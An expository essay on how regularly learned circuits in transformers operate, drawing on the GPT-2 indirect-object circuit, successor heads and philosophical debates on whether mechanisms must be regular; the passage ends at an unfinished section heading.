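# How regularly a learned circuit operates in a neural network: definitions and measurements

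## What is a circuit, and what does it mean for one to work regularly?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks through the computations inside them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically from examples, so even the people who build a network don't know what procedure it has learned. Interpretability researchers try to recover that procedure. Their explanation is often a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one recognisable task, such as continuing a numbered list or picking the right name to finish a sentence.

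An electronic circuit does the same thing whenever current flows, and borrowing the word "circuit" suggests that part of a neural network is just as regular. The word "mechanism" suggests this too. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", traces the term to the idea of a causal mechanism, a function that turns some variables into others and is governed by "lawlike regularities". Papers that report a circuit seldom say how regularly it works, or over what range of cases.

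### The parts of a transformer

Most recent work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers). This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

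A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head distributes a total weight of one over that token and the tokens before it, and adds to the stream a transformed mixture of the vectors at those places. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large share of the weight. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

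$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have made their additions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Since the components only ever add to the stream, a researcher can separate what one head contributed from what the others did.

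Activations are the values that components produce on a given input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that researchers propose represents one property of the input, such as the text being a question. Single neurons often make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

A neural network's computation can be drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph hypothesised to be the mechanism of a particular behaviour, in the usual scientific sense of the parts whose organised activity produces it.

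### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test such hypotheses by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative and measures the effect on the output. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. The paper instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of set affects what the experiment can detect.

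Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the network on a sentence about Mary and John and on the same sentence with other names. The researcher then reruns the first sentence with one head's activation from the second and measures how much the prediction changes. Path patching refines this method by making the swap only along chosen routes from one component to another.

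Both methods show that a component matters, but not what it does, which is hard to determine if the component has several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating an attention head with several functions disrupts all of them at once.

### A circuit that completes a sentence with "Mary"

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The circuit they reported does roughly this in three steps.

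*Duplicate token heads* at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) at the final word, "to", attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to a third group, the *name mover heads*, which then attend less to both Johns. The name movers attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. On average, they give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

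The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the remaining classes, induction heads and the previous token heads that supply them, detect the repetition by a second route. Another class makes the correct answer less likely, and the last contains backups that take over if the main name movers fail. The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of all head-position pairs, because each head counts only at particular positions in the sentence. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves the gap between the two names' logits at 87% of its normal size, which is one measure of what the field calls faithfulness.

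The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, and knocking out the first MLP layer alone makes the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

### What regularity can mean when nothing is random

If someone runs GPT-2 small twice on the sentence about Mary and John, every head produces the same activations both times. The forward pass, the computation from tokens to logits, contains no chance once the weights are fixed. Chatbots vary their answers because software draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities, after the forward pass is over. (Rounding can differ slightly between runs on parallel hardware, normally by too little to matter for a circuit.)

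To claim that a circuit works regularly, we therefore have to identify a type of process and specify where it recurs. Getting the same result when we repeat a single run isn't enough, because every chain of activations in the network would repeat too, including one that ends in a wrong answer or one that arises only on a single strange prompt.

The description of a type of circuit must be general enough to cover different runs. Prompts containing "Mary and John" and "Anna and Tom" produce different activations in nearly every component, but in both runs certain heads attend to the unrepeated name and copy it. To claim that the circuit "works 90% of the time", we must also specify a task distribution, meaning which inputs count and how frequent each one is.

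Barez and colleagues note that when a circuit is meant to explain a general ability, researchers define that ability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, see this usual procedure as weak because the task comes from the researchers' own idea of what the network does, which may not match how the network's computation is divided.

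The indirect-object task shows how much a model's performance can depend on the set of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in either order and the names, places and objects drawn at random from short lists. On these prompts the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They then added a sentence that repeats the correct name, which an English speaker would say leaves the task unchanged. In one example, a remark that Mary had a good day comes between the couple's trip to the store and the clause in which John hands over some milk. With the added sentence, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time.

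Later work found a less visible dependence on the word "and", which joins the two names in all 15 templates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a tool that splits activations into features to examine the signal about where the repeated name first occurred, and found that it records whether the name came before or after "and". They checked this by replacing the outputs of two attention layers, at the second "John", with outputs from altered prompts. Prompts with new names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the gap between the logits, measured from a baseline where those outputs are zero. Prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Because the templates always use "and", measuring the circuit's success on any number of prompts generated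 from them could not have revealed this dependence.

The same thing happens with individual components. Head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10, counting from zero) belongs to the circuit as a duplicate token head. On the templates, it attends from the second "John" to the first, with some attention to the words between them. With the other two duplicate token heads already removed from the circuit, removing this one as well cuts the logit gap from 1.66 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues then fed the model sequences of random tokens, each sequence repeated once, and scored how strongly every head attended to the earlier copy of the current token. The other two duplicate token heads were among the three highest scorers, but head 0.10 was not. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a name that has already occurred, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

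Head 0.10 may well be regular as a detector of repeated names, though Wang and colleagues judged its behaviour on web text by inspection and give no rate. It is not regular as a detector of repeated tokens, and it performs neither function on most words of most documents.

*Successor Heads* (2023) provides a rate, but for a different model. Gould, Ong and colleagues looked for heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They took tokens from eight kinds of list and calculated from the weights what a head would output if it attended to each token alone. A head passed on a token if it promoted the successor above every other member of the list, and they called it a successor head if it passed on more than half of the tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, head L12H0 scored highest.

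Gould and colleagues then took 128 random passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, and measured where this head improved the model's predictions. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the improvement. Another 28.7% fitted none of their categories, and the rest came from completing acronyms, copying, and predicting list items beyond the next one. The 38.2% isn't a success rate for incrementing, because it also depends on what the head attends to in real text and how often there is a list to continue. The list test measures only what the head would output if it were attending to "Monday". Both measurements are sound, but the list test alone gives a poor idea of what the head does in ordinary text.

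L12H0 is probably not unusual. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate rests on human judgement of a small sample of features per head. They used ablation to confirm one case, head 10.2, which is a backup name mover in the indirect-object circuit but also copies digits and helps complete web addresses.

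Head names hide this because researchers usually choose a set of tasks or inputs first and name the heads afterwards. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this practice. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) is unusually explicit about its naming rule. It labels a head by the pattern that explains the largest share of the tokens whose predictions worsen most when the head is ablated. A pattern that explains 30% of those tokens is enough if no other pattern explains more, even if 40% of them remain unexplained.

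### Four sets over which a circuit can be regular

Inputs are the most obvious set. The network and the proposed circuit stay fixed while the prompts vary. One can then measure the share of a stated task distribution on which the three steps occur and produce the right name.

A second set consists of repeated analyses. To identify a circuit, an analyst chooses a sample of prompts, a kind of ablation, and a threshold for what to keep. The eight backup name movers are in the indirect-object circuit partly because of a 2% cut-off that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. If an analyst changes such a setting, or draws new prompts, and gets a different subgraph, the irregularity is in the estimate rather than the mechanism, because the network itself has not changed.

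A circuit can also vary over the course of training, because training changes the weights. Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. A circuit that works on every test prompt at one checkpoint may be missing from an earlier one, or may run through different attention heads at a later one.

Finally, a circuit may or may not recur across training runs. Universality is the claim that networks learn the same circuit even when they start from different random weights or differ in size or design. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. That is fairly impressive regularity across models, but the 38.2% figure comes from one head in one of them.

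## Must a mechanism work regularly to count as a mechanism?

Philosophers of science have argued over this question since 2005, mostly with examples from biology. The debate grew out of an older one about explanation. In the mid-twentieth century, the leading view was that we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and a description of the circumstances. Biology has few suitable laws, and philosophers now known as the new mechanists proposed that biologists instead explain by describing mechanisms.

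Most of the later dispute refers back to *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitters, molecules that drift across the gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The paper calls mechanisms regular because they run the same way "always or for the most part" under the same conditions.

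Machamer and colleagues locate this regularity in the steps. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, such as drifting or binding, by which one stage produces the next. If we can't say what an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. They add that these regularities are not accidental, so they support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if one base in a stretch of DNA had been different, and the cell had built its protein as usual, the protein would have bound more tightly. They don't think these regularities need a law of nature behind them. Biologists explain how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for instance, even though no law describes the binding.

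### Explaining a kind of event and explaining one event

An account of neurotransmitter release normally explains how release happens in general. Philosophers call this type-level explanation, and they call an explanation of a single occurrence token-level. Scientists' wording often doesn't make clear which they mean. Andersen notes in *A field guide to mechanisms* that "the calcium ion channel" can refer to a kind of channel or to the one under the microscope.

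The argument for requiring regularity begins with type-level explanation. Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, quotes Andersen's view that neuroscientists want to explain what happens when neurons fire in general, not what happens when one neuron fires once. The new mechanists hold that the world contains only particular things, such as a single release of neurotransmitter and the causal steps that led to it. A general explanation is therefore true or false because of what happens in particular cases. One case doesn't show what happens in the others, so the explanation is true only if there are many cases and the steps lead to the outcome in enough of them. Krickel adds that philosophers who accept one-off mechanisms also need some version of this requirement if they think any general mechanistic explanation is true.

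In *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, Andersen makes a related point in reply to Bert Leuridan, who had argued that mechanisms depend on regularities and hence on laws. Andersen answers that laws describe regularities and mechanisms explain them. Breeders and early geneticists knew stable patterns of inheritance long before anyone knew how cells transmit traits, and those patterns were the reason to look for a mechanism. Circuit research usually starts with a regular behaviour too. Wang and colleagues, for example, set out to explain GPT-2 small's near-perfect record on their sentences about Mary and John. But a regular behaviour doesn't guarantee a regular mechanism, because different parts of a network could produce the same behaviour on different occasions.

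The critics reject different parts of this argument. Jim Bogen denies that producing an effect has anything to do with producing it regularly, while Stuart Glennan rejects the claim that mechanisms explain only kinds of events.

### Bogen's mechanism that usually fails

Bogen's example is neurotransmitter release. An electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell and opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium causes small sacs of neurotransmitter to fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release their contents into the gap between cells. More often than not, this process fails to release any neurotransmitter. Neuroscientists still accept it as the explanation of release, even though, as Krickel points out, they don't know what causes the failures. Her second example is cancer. DNA damage passed on as cells divide explains how tumours arise, although most damaged cells never lead to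 one.

If that is right, a mechanism needn't work "for the most part". A defender of regularity can reply that the failures only look irregular. Perhaps something differs each time the process fails, and a full description of the conditions would reveal a mechanism that always works when they hold. Bogen calls this belief "an article of faith". It may be true, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out causes that operate irregularly, and he thinks an account of causal explanation should leave room for them.

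The example rests on Bogen's view, stated in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005), that causal productivity and regularity are "by no means the same thing". His later paper, *Causally productive activities* (2007), takes its argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that "cause" is a highly abstract word that we understand through particular activities such as pulling, scraping and burning. On her view, a flame that burns a piece of paper has caused something, regardless of what other flames do. Machamer and colleagues had cited Anscombe for much the same point, so Bogen could claim to be following their account of activities further than they had. According to Andersen, Bogen was the first of the new mechanists to drop regularity from the definition of a mechanism, and he persuaded Machamer to do the same.

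The reply about hidden conditions is much stronger for a neural network than for a nerve cell. Since a forward pass is deterministic, a circuit that succeeds on one prompt and fails on another must do so because the prompts differ. That doesn't make the circuit regular across prompts. Bogen's example applies to neural networks better than his remark about faith does. A circuit could fail on most of the prompts that trigger it and still be what produces the behaviour on the others.

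Bogen seems right that "for the most part" asks too much, and the philosophers who defend regularity against him mostly concede it.

He has not shown that a mechanism can lack regularity altogether. A process that releases neurotransmitter on one pulse in five, day after day, fails most of the time but is still regular in an ordinary sense.

### Glennan's mechanism that runs once

Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, argues that the literary critic Roland Barthes was killed by a mechanism that will not operate again. Barthes died in 1980 after a laundry truck hit him in a Paris street. He was walking home from a lunch with François Mitterrand, and slightly different timing would have saved him.

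Glennan calls a one-off mechanism ephemeral and sets three conditions. The parts must interact in ways that general claims can describe, of the form "changing this property of one part changes that property of another". Chance or outside factors may have brought the parts together. Their arrangement must be short-lived, unstable and not an instance of a type that occurs elsewhere. An example is the death of Roland Barthes, who was hit by a laundry truck after lunch with Mitterrand, since neither such lunches nor such accidents happened regularly.

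The condition about general claims keeps a good deal of regularity in the account. Glennan needs this condition because a list of earlier events doesn't show which of their properties mattered. In an example he borrows from Christopher Hitchcock, a billiard player chalks the cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The strike gives the cue ball both momentum and a blue mark, but only the momentum helps explain where the eight ball ends up. Similarly, the truck injured Barthes because it was solid and moving fast, and the name of the laundry on its side made no difference. We know this from what heavy vehicles do to human bodies in general.

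Glennan applies the condition strictly. He imagines a student who takes his own life after a bereavement, a separation and failed exams. No reliable generalisation connects those circumstances to suicide, so in Glennan's view they don't explain the student's death, even if they did lead to it. Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms are therefore chance arrangements of parts that each behave fairly predictably, which means he requires regularity of the steps rather than of the whole process.

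Whether a process counts as one-off also depends on how finely we describe it. Historians sometimes say that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War, and sometimes that Europe's alliances and arms race made a war almost inevitable. Glennan thinks these claims are compatible, because the outbreak of that particular war on that date had an ephemeral mechanism, while "a war between the great powers" may have had a stable one. But some such disagreements are about the facts, and changing the description doesn't resolve them. For example, some historians think American industry made Allied victory in the Second World War nearly certain, while others think it was a close call.

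A neural network could contain something very like an ephemeral mechanism. Its weights are fixed, so each attention head applies the same function on every run, but a strange prompt might make several heads interact in a way that no other prompt does. An attribution graph, which traces a network's computation on a single prompt, could describe that interaction without showing whether it recurs.

### What is lost without regularity

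In *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, DesAutels (2011) argues that the definition of a mechanism should be stochastic, meaning that it should allow mechanisms to work with some probability. DesAutels reasons that if mechanisms had to be fully regular, too few processes would qualify for the idea to be interesting or useful, and that if they didn't have to be regular at all, knowing a mechanism would no longer help anyone predict what will happen or plan an intervention.

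This is an argument from usefulness, and Bogen could accept all of it, because a chain of causes can produce an effect even if it helps nobody predict anything. The dilemma is a problem only for people who want to use mechanisms for prediction and control, which includes most people who study neural networks for practical reasons. An engineer who disables a circuit to stop an unwanted output expects that the circuit would otherwise produce that output again.

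Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, defends a broad regularity requirement and classifies the ways and places in which a mechanism can be regular. One of her reasons is that regularity distinguishes a mechanism from the other causal processes around it. In GPT-2 small, all 144 attention heads add something to the residual stream on every run, and many of those additions shift the final logits slightly. From one run of the sentence about Mary and John, it would be hard to tell which of these influences belong to a mechanism for finding the right name and which just happened to shift the logits in the same direction. Across many sentences, the heads that keep attending to the unrepeated name stand out.

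Glennan's alternative is to identify the relevant parts from general knowledge of how such parts interact. That works for trucks because people have long experience of heavy objects. It works less well for attention heads, because researchers are often still trying to find out what a given head does in general.

Networks do offer a third way of separating relevant causes from background ones. In *A field guide to mechanisms*, Andersen objects that the usual methods of discovery can't be applied to ephemeral mechanisms, because nobody can experiment on them repeatedly. That is true of Barthes's death, but a researcher can rerun a forward pass as often as necessary, ablating a different head each time, and so establish that a head contributed to one output. These experiments can't establish that the head contributes to outputs of that kind. Andersen's other reason therefore still applies, which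 is that a chain known from one case can't support the generalisations that scientific explanations rely on, as regular mechanisms can.

Baetu's argument concerns evidence. In *Chance, Experimental Reproducibility, and Mechanistic Regularity* (2014), Baetu observes that when scientists have worked out a mechanism, they have shown that it produces its phenomenon at a reproducible rate. If a phenomenon occurs too rarely to reproduce, experimenters can't distinguish it from accidental background events. They also can't test whether changing a part changes the phenomenon, so they can't show that the proposed mechanism is responsible. They then have no reason to attribute the phenomenon to an irregular mechanism rather than to chance.

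Baetu's condition allows a low rate, so the low rate of neurotransmitter release is not a counterexample. But the condition also requires the rate to be reproducible, which may be a problem. Krickel quotes neuroscientists who report that individual nerve terminals have different probabilities of release and that these probabilities can change over time. A reproducible average over many terminals might satisfy Baetu's condition, but it would give little information about any one terminal.

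In a neural network, Baetu's worry applies to claims about what function a head performs, but not to claims about its effect on a single prompt. If ablating a head changes the answer to one prompt, the change will be the same on every repetition, so chance isn't a rival explanation. But one success would have been weak evidence that Wang and colleagues' name movers copy names, because ordinary heads sometimes promote the right name too. The claim is credible because the name movers promoted the right name far more often than an average head.

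Baetu also distinguishes two kinds of regularity, succeeding reliably and working in the same way each time. A mechanism can have the first without the second. For example, mathematical models suggest that one network of interacting molecules can settle into several stable states. A high score on a behavioural test is evidence that a neural network succeeds reliably, but researchers need to look inside the neural network to learn whether it took the same steps each time.

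### Two senses of "mechanism"

Andersen suggests that the two sides partly mean different things by "mechanism". In one sense, which she ties to scientific practice, a mechanism is something that recurs or easily could. Scientists identify a repeated pattern, find the conditions under which it occurs, and break the process into parts. In the other sense, any causal chain is a mechanism, even one that could happen only once. This second sense belongs to metaphysics, where it is used to describe the whole world as layers of causes, and it is closer to what early modern philosophers meant by the word. It is of little use to scientists in deciding how to investigate something.

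On this reading, Glennan starts from the scientific sense of "mechanism" and reaches the metaphysical one by dropping the requirement that the phenomenon recur. Much of the disagreement then disappears, because Andersen doesn't deny that a chain of causes led to Barthes's death, and Glennan doesn't claim that this chain explains how critics die in general. A disagreement remains about how much regularity a general explanation needs, and giving the two senses different names doesn't settle it.

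Interpretability researchers mostly use "mechanism" in the scientific sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the term refers to "lawlike regularities", an even stronger requirement than that of the new mechanists, who turned to mechanisms because biology has so few laws. The names of circuits also suggest the scientific sense. Wang and colleagues claimed a circuit for indirect object identification, a task with endlessly many instances, rather than for a single sentence. Gould and colleagues' cut-off for a successor head, more than half of the list items, is close to a numerical version of "for the most part".

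The word "circuit" is ambiguous in a way that can make regularity look easier to establish than it is. Krickel notes that philosophers sometimes use "mechanism" for a machine-like structure and sometimes for a sequence of causes. A machine still exists when it is idle, but a sequence exists only while it is happening. If a circuit is a set of heads and the weights that connect them, it is present on every run, because the weights don't change between runs. If it is a sequence, in which some heads detect a repeated name and others then copy the remaining one, it occurs only on runs where those steps take place, and the constant presence of the heads doesn't show how often that happens.

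The choice of sense matters in practice when a model makes an error. GPT-2 small sometimes preferred the wrong name when Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary to the prompt. Suppose an engineer traces one of these errors through the network, ablates each head in turn, and finds the ones that made the model favor "John". She may then have a complete and correct explanation of that error, but she can't tell from it whether the next prompt of the same form will also produce an error, or whether the same heads would cause it. To find out, she would have to trace more prompts and count how often the error occurs and how often those heads cause it.

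## How regular, and at which point?

Philosophers of mechanism have largely stopped including regularity in the definition of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they have broadly adopted a minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition omits regularity so that mechanisms that work only once, or irregularly, can qualify. Researchers who show that a circuit is a mechanism in this sense still have to measure how often it works.

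Andersen drew up her taxonomy to defend the regularity requirement, but it is useful even to people who reject it. The taxonomy separates how regular a mechanism is from where in its operation the regularity holds or breaks down.

### Four places where a mechanism can be regular

Krickel lists four locations where a mechanism can be regular: the arrival of relevant inputs, the triggering of the mechanism, the connections between its components, and the production of the phenomenon. A nerve cell can be regular at some of these locations and irregular at others. For example, electrical pulses might arrive at long and unpredictable intervals but trigger the release of neurotransmitter every time. Krickel's own theory concerns only the production of the phenomenon, because she wants to know what makes a general explanation true, and that doesn't depend on how often the mechanism starts. She adds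 that people who want to use a mechanism to intervene may have to consider the other locations too.

In the circuit that completes a sentence with "Mary", the relevant input is a repeated name. The circuit triggers when the duplicate token heads detect the repetition. The internal steps run from those heads to the name movers, and the outcome is the model's prediction.

Andersen and Krickel use examples from biology, so the locations have to be translated for neural networks. Suppose a prompt is drawn at random from a task distribution. Let $T$ be the event that the prompt contains the task, $A$ the event that the circuit is active, and $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ the events that its successive steps take place. Let $A \to B$ be the event that the circuit is active and brings about the behaviour $B$. Each location then corresponds to a probability.

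| Location | Question about the "Mary" circuit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of inputs | How often does text contain two names and repeat one? | $P(T)$ |
| Triggering | When it does, how often does the circuit become active? | $P(A \mid T)$ |
| Internal steps | When the earlier steps have happened, how often does the next one follow? | $P(S_{k+1} \mid S_1, \ldots, S_k)$ |
| Outcome | When the circuit is active, how often does it produce the right name? | $P(A \to B \mid A)$ |

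The probability in the bottom row is the success rate. It uses $A \to B$ rather than $B$ alone because the model can produce the right name by another route even while the circuit is active.

If "active" means that the first step has occurred, the success rate is the product of the probabilities of everything that has to happen afterwards:

$$P(A \to B \mid A) = P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\cdots P(A \to B \mid S_1, \ldots, S_n).$$

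Small failures therefore add up. If three links must hold after the circuit is triggered, and each holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have held, the circuit succeeds only 73% of the time. A success rate of 30% could come from three links that each hold about two times in three, or from two perfect links and one that holds 30% of the time. To explain the circuit's errors, an engineer needs to know which links fail and how often. In *What Would Hume Say?*, Andersen similarly argues that the regularity of each stage in a biological mechanism is informative about the mechanism and gives scientists further patterns to explain.

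The choice of test set can fix some of these probabilities in advance. Every prompt that Wang and colleagues generated from their templates repeats a name, so $P(T)$ is 1, and results on those prompts can't show how often the circuit is triggered in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues also assume triggering in their list test for successor heads, and measure only the outcome.

### When is a circuit active?

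Every attention head in a transformer computes on every input, so a circuit has no distinct triggering moment like the one in a nerve cell, when a pulse opens closed calcium channels. If "active" meant only that the heads had run, every circuit would be active on every prompt. Researchers therefore have to set a threshold to measure triggering.

Ablation gives them a way to do it. Take some quantity $m$ that the circuit is supposed to affect. Measure it on a prompt $x$ in the normal network, then measure it again with the relevant part of the circuit, $C$, ablated. The circuit counts as active on $x$ if the difference is larger than a chosen value $\tau$:

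$$\left|\,m(x) - m_{\setminus C}(x)\,\right| > \tau.$$

The gap between the logits of the right name and the wrong one is a bad choice for $m$, though the obvious one, because it inflates the success rate by excluding many failures. Suppose the duplicate token heads detect a repeated name, but the signal is lost before it reaches the name movers. Ablating the circuit then barely changes the gap, so the run counts as inactive and is left out of the success rate.

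It is better to measure something early in the circuit, such as how much ablating the duplicate token heads changes what the S-inhibition heads write. A run can then count as active even if it goes wrong later.

Choosing the threshold $\tau$ is a separate decision. If the effects on a thousand prompts fall into two groups, one close to zero and the other well away from it, any threshold between the groups gives the same result. If the effects are spread evenly, every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and researchers would do better to report the success rate at several. They should also state which kind of ablation they used, since that can change the effects.

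### Failing in a regular way

Andersen accepts that a mechanism can fail more often than it succeeds and still be regular. As Krickel reads her, the mechanism is regular if we can identify what interfered with it whenever it fails (which Krickel calls "interrupted regularity"), or if it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases, even a low one ("frequented regularity").

Neurotransmitter release is an example of a process that succeeds at a steady rate. Andersen describes Bogen's example, in which only about 10% of the sacs in a nerve cell release their contents under the right conditions. She replies that the 10% is itself a consistent pattern, and that a larger mechanism uses it to reduce noisy firing between cells. If she is right, the process looks unreliable by itself but does what the larger mechanism requires.

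Krickel agrees that a mechanism can support a general explanation if it always works except when something identifiable interferes. But she complains that scientists rarely know what interfered and accept the explanation anyway. She also repeats Bogen's objection that there may be no hidden interference.

That objection is weak for a neural network, because every failure has a cause in the activations. A researcher can look for it by patching activations from a successful run into a failed one until the answer changes. But this makes interrupted regularity too easy to establish. Some difference in the activations will account for any failed prompt, so a researcher with 280 failures could list 280 unrelated causes, and the list would not help predict what happens on the next prompt.

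Identifying interference is informative only if one description covers many failures and predicts new ones. The extra sentence about Mary that Wang and colleagues added to their prompts partly meets this standard, since it greatly increased how often GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. But the right name still had the higher probability on most of those prompts, so something else about the prompts must separate the failures from the successes.

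Krickel has several objections to relying on a steady rate. Real rates may not be steady, as with the nerve terminals whose probability of release changes over time. A rate of 0% is steady, so unless Andersen sets a minimum, everything that never causes a phenomenon would count as explaining it. Krickel also asks why a mechanism that brings about a phenomenon in only 5% of cases should explain that phenomenon and not whatever it produces in the other 95%.

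A further difficulty with neural networks is that two large random samples from the same set of templates will give almost the same success rate, however strangely the circuit behaves. Suppose a circuit always works when "and" joins the two names and never works otherwise. Its success rate is then the share of active prompts that contain "and", which stays steady until someone changes the mix of prompts.

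A steady success rate is evidence about the circuit only if it holds when the prompt distribution changes. Andersen describes the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's distinction between the strength of a generalisation, which is how few exceptions it has where it applies, and its stability, which is the range of conditions over which it holds. A success rate on one set of prompts measures strength, and researchers have to vary the set to measure stability.

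It also follows that a success rate of 30% describes the circuit and the prompts together. DesAutels (2015), in *Toward a propensity interpretation of stochastic mechanism for the life sciences*, proposes that mechanisms have probabilistic propensities to produce some outcomes over others, and that science can investigate how stochastic a mechanism is as an objective property. That may be right for nerve cells, if chance plays a real part in them, but a circuit with fixed weights has no chance in it.

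### Krickel's case against a minimum success rate

Krickel asks how a mechanism that usually fails can still make a general explanation true. She starts with the strictest answer, deterministic regularity, which requires the mechanism to produce the phenomenon every time. Almost no biological mechanism would qualify. A weaker requirement, which she calls stochastic regularity, is that the mechanism produce the phenomenon more than half the time, but this still excludes neurotransmitter release and cancer.

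She also objects to the 50% threshold itself. She sees no reason why a mechanism that succeeds exactly half the time should explain nothing when a slightly more reliable one explains its phenomenon. A threshold of 10% or 5% has the same problem, and requiring a "high" rate doesn't specify a number.

Krickel's alternative, which she calls reverse regularity, starts from the phenomenon and works back. She takes an example from Michael Scriven and Wesley Salmon. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, a late complication that attacks the brain, but everyone with paresis has had syphilis, so syphilis still seems to explain paresis. She points out that doctors routinely reason in this direction when they infer a cause from a symptom.

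Full reverse regularity is also too strict a requirement. Dizziness can come from a fall in blood pressure, a disorder of the inner ear or a sedative. Even neurotransmitter release could result from a lightning strike or an experimenter's interference. Requiring a mechanism to produce some minimum share of the cases would be as arbitrary as requiring a minimum success rate.

Krickel therefore replaces fixed minimums with comparisons. Her definitions concern a type of mechanism $A$ and a type of phenomenon $B$. "Brings about" covers both causing a phenomenon and constituting it, as the workings of a nerve cell constitute an electrical pulse.

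| Krickel's term | Definition | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic regularity | Every instance of $A$ brings about an instance of $B$ | $P(A \to B \mid A) = 1$ |
| Stochastic regularity | More than 50% of instances of $A$ bring about instances of $B$ | $P(A \to B \mid A) > 0.5$ |
| Reverse regularity | Instances of $A$ bring about every instance of $B$ | $P(A \to B \mid B) = 1$ |
| Comparative regularity | More instances of $A$ bring about $B$ than bring about any other type $B^*$ | $P(A \to B \mid A) > P(A \to B^* \mid A)$ |
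| Comparative reverse regularity | Instances of $A$ bring about more instances of $B$ than instances of any other type $A^*$ do | $P(A \to B \mid B) > P(A^* \to B \mid B)$ |

On Krickel's account, a mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if and only if it has comparative regularity, comparative reverse regularity or both. A mechanism with comparative regularity explains no other phenomenon better than this one, and if it has comparative reverse regularity, nothing else explains the phenomenon better. Her later chapter *Types of Mechanisms* (2018) keeps both ideas but shortens the names to "regular" and "reversely regular", which can confuse anyone who reads both works.

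When DNA damage doesn't lead to cancer, it often leads to what cancer researchers call occult cancer. Krickel counts this as a single alternative outcome that is more common than cancer, so the mechanism by which DNA damage leads to cancer lacks comparative regularity. But no other type of mechanism produces more cases of cancer, so this one has comparative reverse regularity, and on her account it explains cancer.

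Krickel argues convincingly against fixed minimums, but her comparative standard admits some very weak candidates. A circuit that produced a behaviour on 3 of 400 active prompts would have comparative regularity if no other outcome occurred more than twice. She could reply that the behaviour is still what the circuit does most often. That may be enough for an explanation to be true, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted to predict or prevent the behaviour.

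### A circuit on 1,000 prompts

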